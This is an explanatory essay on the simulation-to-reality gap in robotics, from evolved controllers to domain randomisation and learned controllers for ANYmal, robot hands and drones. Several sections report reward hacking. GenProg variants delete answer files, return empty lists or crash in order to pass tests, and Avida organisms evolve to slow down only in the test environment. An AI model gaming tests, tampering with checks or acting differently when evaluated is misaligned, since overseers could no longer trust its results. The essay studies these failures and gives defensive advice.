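For Gecko, Spider and Snake, the real robot matched the simulation in the early generations and fell behind at around the fiftieth. The controllers first learned movements that also work under real physics, and only later came to depend on the simulator's mistakes. On the other three bodies, the controllers relied on those mistakes from the beginning. Blokky and Salamander slid across the simulated floor in ways the real floor did not allow.

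The trend lines all slope upwards, as the team had expected, but most are weak evidence. For Blokky, Snake and Gecko, the line accounts for 5% or less of the variation in the gap (R²). Part of the reason may be that a straight line fits poorly when the gap first shrinks and then grows. The lines fit best for Salamander and Stingray, where speed rose in simulation but increased little on the real robot.

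The best controllers overall lost no more performance on the real robots than the median ones did, which van Diggelen takes as a sign that overfitting did not cause the gap. But this is only weak evidence against the selection argument, because the median controller had also won a long search. It had beaten about 6,000 candidates, and the best controller had beaten 31 times as many. With the numbers from the earlier example, the best controller's expected gap would be only about a fifth larger, a difference that would be easy to miss with one such controller per body and three short trials of each. The result does suggest that much of the simulator's error depended on the body and affected all of its controllers. For example, if a body slides too easily in the simulator, the median controller benefits as much as the best one.

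The two bodies with the smallest gaps between simulation and reality, Gecko and Spider, both walked on four legs, and their gaps were smaller when they stepped than when they slid. Six bodies are too few to establish a rule, and the thesis presents this pattern only as a hypothesis.

### Flexible methods lose more

If evolution is fitting the simulator's errors, a method that can produce almost any behaviour should lose more performance on real robots than one limited to fewer behaviours. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this on swarms of 20 e-puck robots, comparing nine versions of neuro-evolution, the evolution of neural networks. Some used sophisticated search algorithms or let the network's structure evolve along with its weights. The simplest was EvoStick, the method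 from the overdesign experiment.

For comparison, the team included Chocolate, a constrained method that cannot invent new movements. People had written six simple behaviours in advance, such as moving towards a light or away from other robots, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. Chocolate searches for a good way to combine these and sets their parameters. The team also included a random walk, not optimised for any task, in which each robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle and then turns for a random time.

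The five missions included gathering in a shelter, making round trips between a food source and a nest, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Every design method used the same simulator, had the same budget of 200,000 simulated trials, and produced ten controllers for each mission. Every method also trained its controllers with noise and varied starting positions, a standard precaution against the reality gap.

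In simulation, the evolved networks all beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, they lost most of that advantage and did only marginally better than the random walk, which performed about the same as before. Chocolate lost much less and did significantly better than all the evolved networks. The sophisticated versions of neuro-evolution, which came from years of work on better search algorithms, also lost any advantage they had over the simple ones in simulation.

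Hasselmann and colleagues take the stability of the random walk as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate. The walk is like the single random candidate in the arithmetic above, which has no expected gap because it was not selected for its score. It may also be an easy test, since a robot wandering at random makes no precise movements that the simulator could model incorrectly.

Real robots got stuck against walls and each other, while simulated ones slipped past. The simulated swarm also moved in neat circles, but small differences between the real robots broke up this pattern. Both problems grew worse when the robots crowded together. This may help explain why the evolved networks on the Lisbon boats transferred so much better, as their fitness function penalised boats for coming within three metres of each other.

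The team attributes Chocolate's smaller loss in performance to its smaller range of possible behaviours, which leaves less room to fit the simulator's quirks. The experiment cannot fully separate this effect from the advantage of having building blocks written by people who understood the robots. A constrained method with badly chosen behaviours might transfer just as reliably and still perform poorly.

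*On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (Ligot and Birattari, 2022) compared the simulated and real scores of 1,021 controllers for e-puck swarms, collected from seven earlier studies. For evolved neural networks, the simulated score was typically off by about five times the real score. It was off by about a third of the real score for controllers produced by Chocolate and similar methods, and by slightly less for controllers designed by people.

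Over 43,520 pairs of controllers, the one that scored higher in the simulator used to design them also did better in reality 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is more serious than inflated scores, because if every controller lost the same share of its score, the best one in simulation would still be the best on the robot, and a designer could expect less of it.

A second simulator, with different noise settings, did better. It picked the right controller 54% of the time overall, and 67% of the time when the two came from different kinds of method. It would be natural to conclude that the second simulator was more realistic and that designers should have used it from the start. Ligot and Birattari tried this with EvoStick and Chocolate on two missions:

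| Method | Average loss when designed in the first simulator | Average loss when designed in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick (evolved neural network) | 81% | 86% |
| Chocolate (combines ready-made behaviours) | 29% | 25% |

Changing the simulator made almost no difference. The second simulator had been a better test largely because no controller had been selected for its score there, and it lost that advantage once evolution used it for selection. For the same reason, a developer should keep some tests out of the design process. Even an imperfect simulator can expose a controller that depends on another simulator's mistakes.

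### A gap without a simulator

Even a controller evolved on a physical robot adapts to the conditions of its trials. Nygaard and colleagues evolved gaits on a real four-legged robot that could lengthen and shorten its own legs. Each experiment had only 192 trials, so the team used a ready-made walking program to keep the robot upright while evolution adjusted ten numbers that set its steps, balance and leg lengths.

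Researchers evolved gaits with the motors at 14.8 volts and then tested them at 12 volts, a drop similar to that of a draining battery. The lower voltage reduced the motors' speed and strength by about 20%, but the gaits lost 38% of their speed and 17% of their stability. When the team evolved new gaits at 12 volts, the robot used different leg lengths and walked differently, and it did about as well at low and moderate speeds as it had at the higher voltage.

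## How does evolution exploit flaws in simulators and fitness functions?

If a simulator gets friction slightly wrong, a walking robot may lose some speed. A worse flaw may let a controller win without doing the task at all, because its whole score comes from exploiting the flaw. Researchers swapped stories about such failures for years but seldom published them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected accounts from the people who ran the experiments.

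Many of these cases come from one of two failures, which are easy to confuse. The first is a fitness function that measures the wrong thing. If it rewards speed, a creature can score well by falling over, and even a perfect simulator would not prevent this, because tall things fall over in reality too. The second is a bug in the simulator, such as one that lets a creature swim fast by supplying it with energy from nowhere. The fitness function cannot correct for this, however well it is designed, because it can only score what the simulator reports.

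Testing the winner on a physical robot usually exposes a simulator bug, because the score collapses. The test may not reveal that the fitness function measures the wrong thing. A physical tower that falls over instead of walking can earn the same score as a simulated one, so there is no reality gap, and somebody has to watch it to notice the problem.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

Sims wanted his land creatures to walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. At first, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled over, and some of them somersaulted to travel further. Falling turns the potential energy of a tall body into speed. When a uniform tower falls by pivoting at its base, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a 20-metre tower would average one metre per second over the ten seconds without moving a joint.

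Peter Krcah, who evolved creatures to jump, had similar trouble twice. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest, so that a tower could not score well without moving. Some creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

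Evolution can also exploit flaws in the trials, even if the fitness function is sensible. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects every generation so that evolution could not build the answers in, but the trials always alternated food and poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They were right every time without identifying any object, because they did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward, eating one object and refusing the next.

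Some winning solutions break rules that no expert would think to write down. An evolved system of lenses performed twice as well as designs from an earlier optimisation method and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification set no limit on thickness because a human designer would never have considered such a lens.

### When the simulator is wrong

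Sims's swimmers exploited an error in the way the simulator calculated motion. A simulator moves bodies forward in short time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, which works out the speed and acceleration at the start of each step and treats them as constant until the end. This does little harm in slow movements. For a part that swings on a frictionless spring f times a second, with steps of h seconds, the method multiplies the part's energy at every step by

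1 + (2πfh)²

although the true energy never changes. At a thousand steps per second, a part that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy over that second. A part that twitches ten times a second ends up with about fifty times the energy it started with. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but they benefited from the same kind of error. By twitching small body parts quickly, they drove themselves through the water at unrealistic speeds.

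His jumpers found a different bug, in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which the researchers assumed were more stable. Evolution therefore produced robots with only a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

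In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good program had to stop the aircraft quickly without overstressing the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, like a car's mileage counter passing 999,999. The simulator sometimes recorded this as no force, and therefore as a perfectly gentle landing.

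A failure can be hard to classify as either a misspecified fitness function or a simulator bug. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces to calculate the score. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but low energy was what the physicists wanted. Their model was wrong about atoms in the same place, so the case could also be called a simulator bug.

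An exploit that depends on a bug in the training software can still work after transfer. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves that kept the first level from ending and let it continue scoring. This raised the best published score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug was in the game itself, so the trick works wherever people use the same version. A robot controller moves from a simulator to the physical world, but a software agent may be deployed in an environment with the same bugs as the one it trained in.

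Evolution can exploit the quirks of real hardware too. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature and with that chip's manufacturing quirks. It got worse when he switched off components that were not connected to the main circuit.

### GenProg and its tests

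GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, produced some of the exploits closest to those available to today's coding agents. It starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes variants by copying, deleting and moving pieces of the existing code, scores each one by the tests it passes, and stops when a variant passes every test. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, gave extra weight to the tests that the original program failed, so that variants that fixed the bug had more offspring.

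GenProg had no physics to simulate. The variants ran on a real computer, and the flaws were in the tests and in the software that ran them. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes several examples:

- A web server had a security bug in the function that receives data from users. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used that function, so GenProg removed it. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.
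- MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order, so it passed.
- Other tests compared a program's output with a file containing the correct output. One variant deleted the file of correct answers and output nothing.
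- Two pieces of testing software disagreed about how to read an error code. GenProg produced a program that always crashed, because the crash registered as a pass.

Lehman and colleagues add that the variant that deleted the answer file earned perfect scores for the whole population, because the comparison gave every program full marks when the answers were missing. The researchers saw many programs with perfect scores appear at once, inspected them, and found that all of them were still broken.

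The empty list passed because the test was weak, so more tests of sorting would have caught it. Deleting the answers changed the test itself, and a better set of answers would not have helped if the variants could still delete it. The team had to keep the answers out of the variants' reach or count a missing file as a failure. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for this episode, but that paper does not mention the deletion. It does explain that the team ran variants inside a virtual machine because randomly altered code might do anything to the host computer.

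Evolution could also get around limits on resources. One project capped processor time to stop programs from running forever, but GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, which used no processor time.

According to Lehman and colleagues, better fitness functions or bans on certain actions eventually produced improved programs in all these cases. GenProg's record on a larger set of bugs was much worse. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the repairs and found the following:

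| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported repairs that gave wrong outputs even on the tests' own inputs | 37 of 55 defects |
| Defects for which GenProg produced a correct repair | 2 of 105 |
| Patches that gave correct outputs on the tests but amounted to deleting functionality | 104 of 110 |

Most of the reported repairs had passed because some tests ignored the program's output and checked only that it finished with exit code 0, which normally means that nothing went wrong. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a much simpler system that could only remove functionality. It found correct repairs for three of the defects, one more than GenProg.

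They also corrected the testing scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. With the stronger tests, it produced no patches at all. Its way of rearranging existing code may have been unable to produce most of the right repairs. The tests may also have given the search too little guidance, because most of the programs already passed every test but one, so a variant halfway to a repair scored no better than the original.

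Deleting functionality can be an acceptable repair. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, a retrospective on GenProg, its creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a repair that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. When the team replayed thousands of past requests, the share with a changed response was not statistically different from zero. They argue that such a repair may be acceptable when the hole is serious and nobody is available to fix it properly. They also accept that tests always describe only part of what a program should do, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong.

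### Organisms that slowed down during tests

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran into a different problem when he tried to stop evolution from improving something. He used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors. Avida gives these "digital organisms" numbers to process, and those that process them in useful ways can copy themselves faster (Discover, 2005). The experimenter doesn't have to write a fitness function, because the organisms that copy themselves fastest leave the most descendants.

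Ofria wanted to study how the organisms became resistant to harmful mutations. Faster copying would have confused the results, so he tried to prevent it with a filter.

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused.
2. It put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

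Copying rates stayed level for a while, as Ofria had intended, and then started to rise. He eventually realised that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so the filter let them through. Back in the main population, they received different numbers and copied themselves faster than their parents.

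The filter, which was meant to prevent adaptation, deleted every fast mutant that was also fast in the test environment. The only fast mutants left were those that happened to slow down in response to the test numbers, and their descendants inherited that response. Organisms therefore evolved to behave differently during the test without needing to understand that they were being tested.

Ofria next drew the test numbers from the same random distribution as the numbers in the main population, so organisms could no longer use them to detect the test. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Some organisms now randomly varied whether they did the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and could still benefit from it later. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent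 and removing any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors, which no longer depended on how a mutant behaved in a single separate test.

### Why one patch often exposed another flaw

Evolution favours whatever scores highest, so one large flaw can hide several smaller ones. Suppose real walking can score 10 points, one bug 100 and another 50. A population that finds the 100-point bug will probably keep exploiting it, and the experimenter may never see the 50-point bug. Once a patch removes the larger bug, the smaller one still scores five times as much as walking. Finding it may also be easier than learning to walk, which requires several joints to work together.

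A patch can also create a flaw. Krcah's second score removed the reward for standing still, but it introduced a reward for turning upside down. Lehman and colleagues report a range of outcomes:

| Exploit | Patch | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's tall creatures fell over to gain speed | Let each creature settle before scoring its movement | Creatures evolved to walk, crawl and hop |
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers used physics errors | Correct the errors | Creatures evolved realistic ways of moving |
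| Cheney's small soft robots vibrated across the floor | Raise the minimum size, damp contact with the ground and change the time-step rule | Robots evolved gaits like an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop |
| Networks alternated between eating and refusing | Present food and poison in random order | The trick stopped working |
| Characters in the video game NERO wiggled up vertical walls | Work around a bug in the game engine | The characters walked around the walls |
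| Punch's carbon atoms all occupied one point | Forbid atoms from overlapping | The new structures broke another physical law |

The physicists ended the collaboration after the second failure with carbon, so nobody knows whether a third patch would have been enough. The successful patches generally removed the easy way to score and left a genuine solution that evolution could reach. Sims's creatures had joints and muscles that could move them properly, and even a clumsy crawl earned some points. GenProg often had no such path to a correct repair, which may be why it found no repairs when the tests were better.

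### How common is exploitation?

Lehman and colleagues asked on mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 are not exploits. In one, a six-legged robot had to walk without its feet touching the ground, and in simulation it did so by turning over and walking on its elbows.

The exploits come from many research groups and cover physics simulators, video games, optics and program repair, so one careless laboratory or one bad piece of software cannot explain them. But the collection doesn't show how often exploits occur, because nobody counted the experiments without them. People are also more likely to remember and submit funny or dramatic failures. On the other hand, papers usually describe only the final, successful version of an experiment, so they leave out many exploits that researchers fixed along the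 way. Lehman and colleagues believe that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how often surprises occur.

The collection also misses exploits that nobody noticed. Krcah's creatures improved tenfold, Feldt's programs succeeded almost immediately, and GenProg's population became perfect all at once. An exploit that raised scores by a believable 10% might never have made anyone suspicious.

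Qi and colleagues counted exploits, but only in program repair. Their figures show that exploits can make up most of a system's apparent successes when the tests are weak. The figures are little help in estimating how often the same would happen in a robot simulator.

### Exploits as a way to find bugs

Exploits wasted researchers' time, but they also exposed faults that would otherwise have stayed in the software. Cheney's team learned from its vibrating robots that its rule for choosing time steps failed for small bodies. In a 1996 experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, a simulated robot arm took five times as long as usual to evolve. The researchers watched it turn its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, using the momentum to swing the whole robot around. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, and the arm had evolved to do the task without it.

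Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for loopholes as an opponent would. Weimer suggests asking, before using a test, whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass it. Feldt's faulty aircraft brake gave him the idea of using evolution to search for bugs on purpose, and his work became an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

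## How did training in simulation later produce working robots?

Fixing a simulator's errors one at a time never removes all of them. In 1997, Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, proposed leaving many of the errors in place and preventing the controller from exploiting them. Twenty years later, researchers using reinforcement learning applied much the same idea to robot hands, walking robots and drones. Some of their controllers outperformed anything engineers had written by hand for the same machines.

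### Minimal simulations

Jakobi began with two unavoidable faults of simulators, which leave out most of the world and model the rest slightly inaccurately. For each fault, he stated a condition that a controller should meet to transfer to a real robot.

1. The controller depends only on the features that the designer has deliberately modelled, which Jakobi called the base set, and on nothing else in the simulator.
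2. The controller tolerates the differences between those modelled features and the real ones.

He hypothesised that a controller meeting both conditions would make the real robot do the task reliably, however crude the simulator was, even if the robot moved differently than in simulation.

Jakobi used randomness to make evolution satisfy the conditions. Between trials, his simulators randomly change every feature that has no basis in reality, so a controller that relies on such a feature will fail some trials. They also vary the features modelled on the real world, by roughly as much as the designer thinks the model may be wrong. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, which favours controllers that cope with every version of the simulator.

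The simulation has to vary between trials, because a controller can evolve to rely on noise that is always there. Jakobi and his colleagues saw this in 1995, when they made a simulator noisier than reality. Evolution produced controllers that used the extra noise and failed on the real robot.

He tested the method on Khepera, the small wheeled robot from the early corridor experiments. The robot drove up the stem of a T-shaped maze, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. By then it had left the light behind, so reacting to its current sensor readings was not enough.

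The simulator represented the maze's junction with two separate corridors. The robot drove to the end of the first, which was straight, and the program then moved it into the middle of the second, facing the wall. This imitated the maze fairly well except behind the robot, where the simulator had a wall and a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the size of the corridors, the robot's starting angle, and the way its wheels and sensors responded.

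The simulator was about 300 lines of code. It simulated more than 17 months of driving in about four hours on one workstation, roughly 3,000 times faster than real time. Jakobi then tested an evolved controller 60 times on a real Khepera robot, in corridors of three widths, and it succeeded every time. One of the corridors was 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi moved on to a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Colliding legs and a dragging belly are hard to simulate, but neither occurs when the robot walks properly. The simulator therefore had to be accurate only for good walking, and the fitness function penalised anything else. Evolution took about 14 hours and covered more than 11 weeks of simulated time. The real robot walked around, turned away from objects and backed off when it hit one. It had no sensors to record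 how its legs moved, so Jakobi could not provide measurements, which makes this evidence weaker than the 60 maze trials. The evidence also supports only half of the method, because the simulator turned out to be accurate enough without random variation.

The method requires the designer to know in advance which features a successful behaviour will involve. Jakobi accepted that for many robots this would not be obvious, and that successful behaviour might be no easier to model than failure. A hand turning an object, for example, depends constantly on contact and friction. Too much randomness also prevents any reliable controller from evolving. Even with noise in training, the swarm controllers that Hasselmann and colleagues evolved transferred badly.

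### Domain randomisation

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to locate objects using only simulated pictures of objects with random, unrealistic textures. They argued that if the pictures vary enough, the real world may look to the network like just another variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even when other things partly hid them, and it worked well enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

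Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, measured how much the randomisation contributed. Their network estimated the orientation of a Rubik's cube from three camera images. Without randomisation, its error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which made it useless on the real cube. Randomisation raised the error in simulation slightly, to 6.5 degrees, but reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees.

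Other researchers randomised the simulator's physics. A 2018 project by Tan and colleagues was one of the first to do this for legged robots, according to *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Tan's team varied the robot's mass, the friction of the floor, the strength of the motors and the delay before commands took effect.

Engineers have still worked to make their simulators accurate, although Jakobi had hoped that enough variation would make accuracy stop mattering. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that they usually build a simulator close to the real setup and calibrate it before randomising. Calibration makes it more likely that the real conditions fall within the randomised range.

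### A robot hand

Akkaya and colleagues also trained a controller for a five-fingered hand, which had to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. The score was the number of successes in a row, up to 50, before the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

In earlier work, the team had spent months choosing by hand how widely to vary the simulator's properties, so they automated the choice. Training began in a single version of the simulator. As the controller improved, the algorithm widened the ranges of friction, mass and other properties, which kept the task difficult but possible. The team tested each controller 500 times in simulation and ten times on the real hand.

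| Controller | Average score in simulation | Average score on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Controller from 2018, tested again | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, narrow ranges | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium ranges | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, wide ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, wider ranges and longer training | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, widest ranges and longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

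The fairest comparison is between the controller trained with manually chosen ranges and the one trained with wide automatic ranges, because both had the same training time and settings. The first scored slightly higher in simulation, but the second did about five times as well on the real hand. A developer who saw only the simulated scores would have picked the worse controller. Across all seven controllers, the correlation between simulated and real scores is about 0.69, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. Simulated scores were therefore a useful guide to real ones but could not replace tests on the hand.

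A controller's success on one robot hand did not guarantee that it would work as well on a modified version. The 2018 controller averaged 18.8 on the real hand when the team first tested it. By 2019 they had changed both the hand and the simulator, and the same controller averaged 4.0.

The same approach produced a controller that enabled the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the learned controller carried them out. The best controllers took months to train, while the team kept changing the network and the training setup. The controllers had a form of memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that the controllers used it to adjust to a particular hand during a trial. Jakobi's maze controller had needed its memory only to recall where the lamp was.

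### Legged robots and racing drones

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Springs in its 12 joint drives make its motors hard to model. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained controllers for it in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*.

1. They took the masses and dimensions of its parts from the design files and estimated how far off these might be.
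2. They moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes and recorded the commands, the joint movements and the resulting turning forces. A small neural network learned from this data to predict the force that each motor would produce.
3. They combined that network with a simulator of the rigid body. A controller then learned by reinforcement learning on 30 versions of ANYmal, whose masses varied by up to 15% and whose joints were up to 2 centimetres out of place.
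4. They copied the controller onto the real robot.

A training session covered about 250 million simulated steps in roughly four hours on a desktop computer. ANYmal then ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating its previous record of 1.2. It had reached 1.58 in simulation, so the reality gap was about 5%, compared with 68% for the evolved gaits of the small quadruped that Mouret and colleagues studied. A second controller, for getting the robot back on its feet after a fall, succeeded from all nine positions the team tried after they relaxed a limit on joint speed. The controllers kept working for more than three months, while the robot became worn, gained about 2 kilograms and received a drive with a much stiffer spring.

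A robot can cross rough ground better if it adjusts to the surface. Ha and colleagues describe a method from 2020 that uses two controllers. The first, the teacher, trains in simulation with information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each foot. The second, the student, learns to copy the teacher's actions but receives only recent readings from the robot's sensors. To copy well, the student has to infer whether the ground is slippery from how the robot's legs have been moving. The student crossed rough terrain better than conventional controllers. By 2023, the ANYmal robot could choose among several learned skills as it moved, and in *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) it climbed onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

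Drones followed a similar course. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report that controllers trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. Kaufmann and colleagues, who published this work in 2023, combined domain randomisation with careful measurement of the real drone. The airflow around a fast-moving drone is difficult to simulate, and in 2021 some of the same researchers had trained a neural network to correct the standard equations for it. The simulator doesn't have to get collisions right, because a drone that flies well touches nothing. Racing resembles Jakobi's walking task in this respect.

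### Why did progress come when it did?

Ha and colleagues credit the rapid progress to deep learning, better simulators, and robots that were capable and affordable. These arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The switch from evolution to reinforcement learning is an obvious possible explanation. Reinforcement learning calculates how to change a network's weights instead of changing them at random, and this advantage should grow with the size of the network. Jakobi's eight-legged robot needed only 177 evolved numbers, partly because he fixed the network's layout and used the same circuit for every leg. Later controllers could process camera images.

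But reinforcement learning was first used on real robots in the 1990s, on relatively simple tasks, according to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026). Ha and colleagues mention a small two-legged robot that learned to walk in under 20 minutes in 2005, helped by its large feet. They also describe Learning Locomotion, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA gave six teams the same four-legged robot. Four of the teams had completed the challenge by the time it ended in 2009, but learning made up only a small part of their software. For years, then, reinforcement learning had limits much like those of evolution. Comparing the two methods fairly would require running an evolutionary algorithm in a modern simulator, on the same robot and with the same amount of computing.

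Controllers trained with reinforcement learning also exploited simulators. Ha and colleagues describe a popular simulated humanoid that, when rewarded for moving forward, often vibrates its joints at high speed and glides along. Sims's swimmers had done something similar in 1994. Engineers now discourage this by penalising jerky movements and rewarding the robot for lifting its feet, but Ha and colleagues call balancing these terms laborious. Designers still build their own knowledge into the score, as they did in evolutionary robotics.

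Faster simulators are a second possible explanation, but speed alone cannot account for the change. Jakobi's maze simulator ran about 3,000 times faster than real time in 1997, while Hwangbo's ran about 1,000 times faster. Jakobi's was fast because it left out nearly everything, whereas Hwangbo's calculated the motion of a whole walking robot, including the forces when its feet hit the ground. Older simulators often treated the ground as a set of springs, which let feet sink in unless the program used very short time steps, and these made the simulation slow. New methods for simulating rigid contact removed much of that slowdown. Simulators running on graphics processors later made it possible to train thousands of simulated robots at once.

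The clearest experimental evidence concerns the motors. Hwangbo and colleagues repeated their training with two other motor models and kept the rest of the procedure the same. One model assumed perfect motors that responded instantly, and the other was a detailed set of equations that the team had spent more than a week tuning. With either model, the real robot fell before completing a single step. Fast simulation, reinforcement learning and randomised bodies were not enough without a model learned from the real motors.

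This result may not apply to every robot. The robot in Tan's 2018 project had simpler motors, which equations could describe well enough. Many newer quadrupeds have motors with little gearing, whose force is easier to control. Ha and colleagues cite several robots whose controllers transferred from simulation without randomised physics. One of these successes was attributed in large part to making the joints yield slightly when pushed, which reduced the effect of the simulator's errors. Good hardware, accurate models and randomisation can therefore partly substitute for one another.

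Money is the hardest explanation to assess. Training ANYmal's controllers took one desktop computer, so a lack of money for computing had not held walking robots back. The robot hand, however, used custom equipment, months of training and machines with eight graphics processors each. Spending also produced the cheaper robots and shared simulators that other laboratories then used, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of those robots and simulators.

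### Simulation-trained robots in 2026

Some of these robots now do commercial work. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026), Agility Robotics used simulation to train the controller that coordinates the whole body of its humanoid robot, Digit. The logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler use Digit. NVIDIA makes the simulation software and has an interest in presenting it well, but Digit does paid work for outside companies, which almost no evolved controller did.

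Other recent results are further from regular use. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that Skild AI trained a system to play soccer with real robots through more than 140 years of simulated matches against itself. The system had first practised drills based on human movements, so it did not learn the game from a score alone. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), another NVIDIA account, describes researchers moving on from walking to jobs such as aligning gears, connecting cables and assembling small parts.

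Aljalbout and colleagues explain why handling objects remains harder to transfer from simulation than walking or flying. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction changes with speed. An object in a robot's grip can suddenly stick, slip or come loose. To save time, simulators usually reduce a contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, and a controller trained on that rule may let the object slip. Most simulators also treat objects as rigid, so they model cloth and food poorly. Cameras, draining batteries and worn parts cause further errors.

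Adding real data to simulated training data can help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a method that trains on simulated data and demonstrations from real robots. The method raised the average success rate from 45% to 83% on six real tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. *Physical AI* also notes the risk that a robot that succeeds in calibrated conditions may still fail in untested ones.

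Humanoid robots are still too unreliable at household work for a household to depend on them. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports results that the company Figure published for its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them. The robots completed whole tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 56% of trials. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9%, so the improvement came from data about people rather than from a better simulator.

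### How long the obstacle lasted

Jakobi published the central idea and showed it working on a real robot, but twenty years passed between his maze experiment and Tobin's work with simulated images. Within about two years of Tobin's work, controllers trained in simulation could make a dog-sized robot run at record speed and turn objects in a robotic hand. By 2023 they were beating champion drone pilots.

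Little of this was easy to predict. In 2015, DARPA held a contest for humanoid robots, and most teams relied on planning with simplified models of the body. According to Ha and colleagues, the contest showed that humanoids were nowhere near ready for real-world work. A forecaster who then extrapolated from the previous two decades would have been badly wrong about four-legged robots by 2019 and about humanoids in warehouses by 2026. It would also have been wrong to conclude from Jakobi's 1997 paper that the reality gap would soon close. The paper's idea was sound, but walking robots also needed better contact physics, larger networks and accurate models of their motors.

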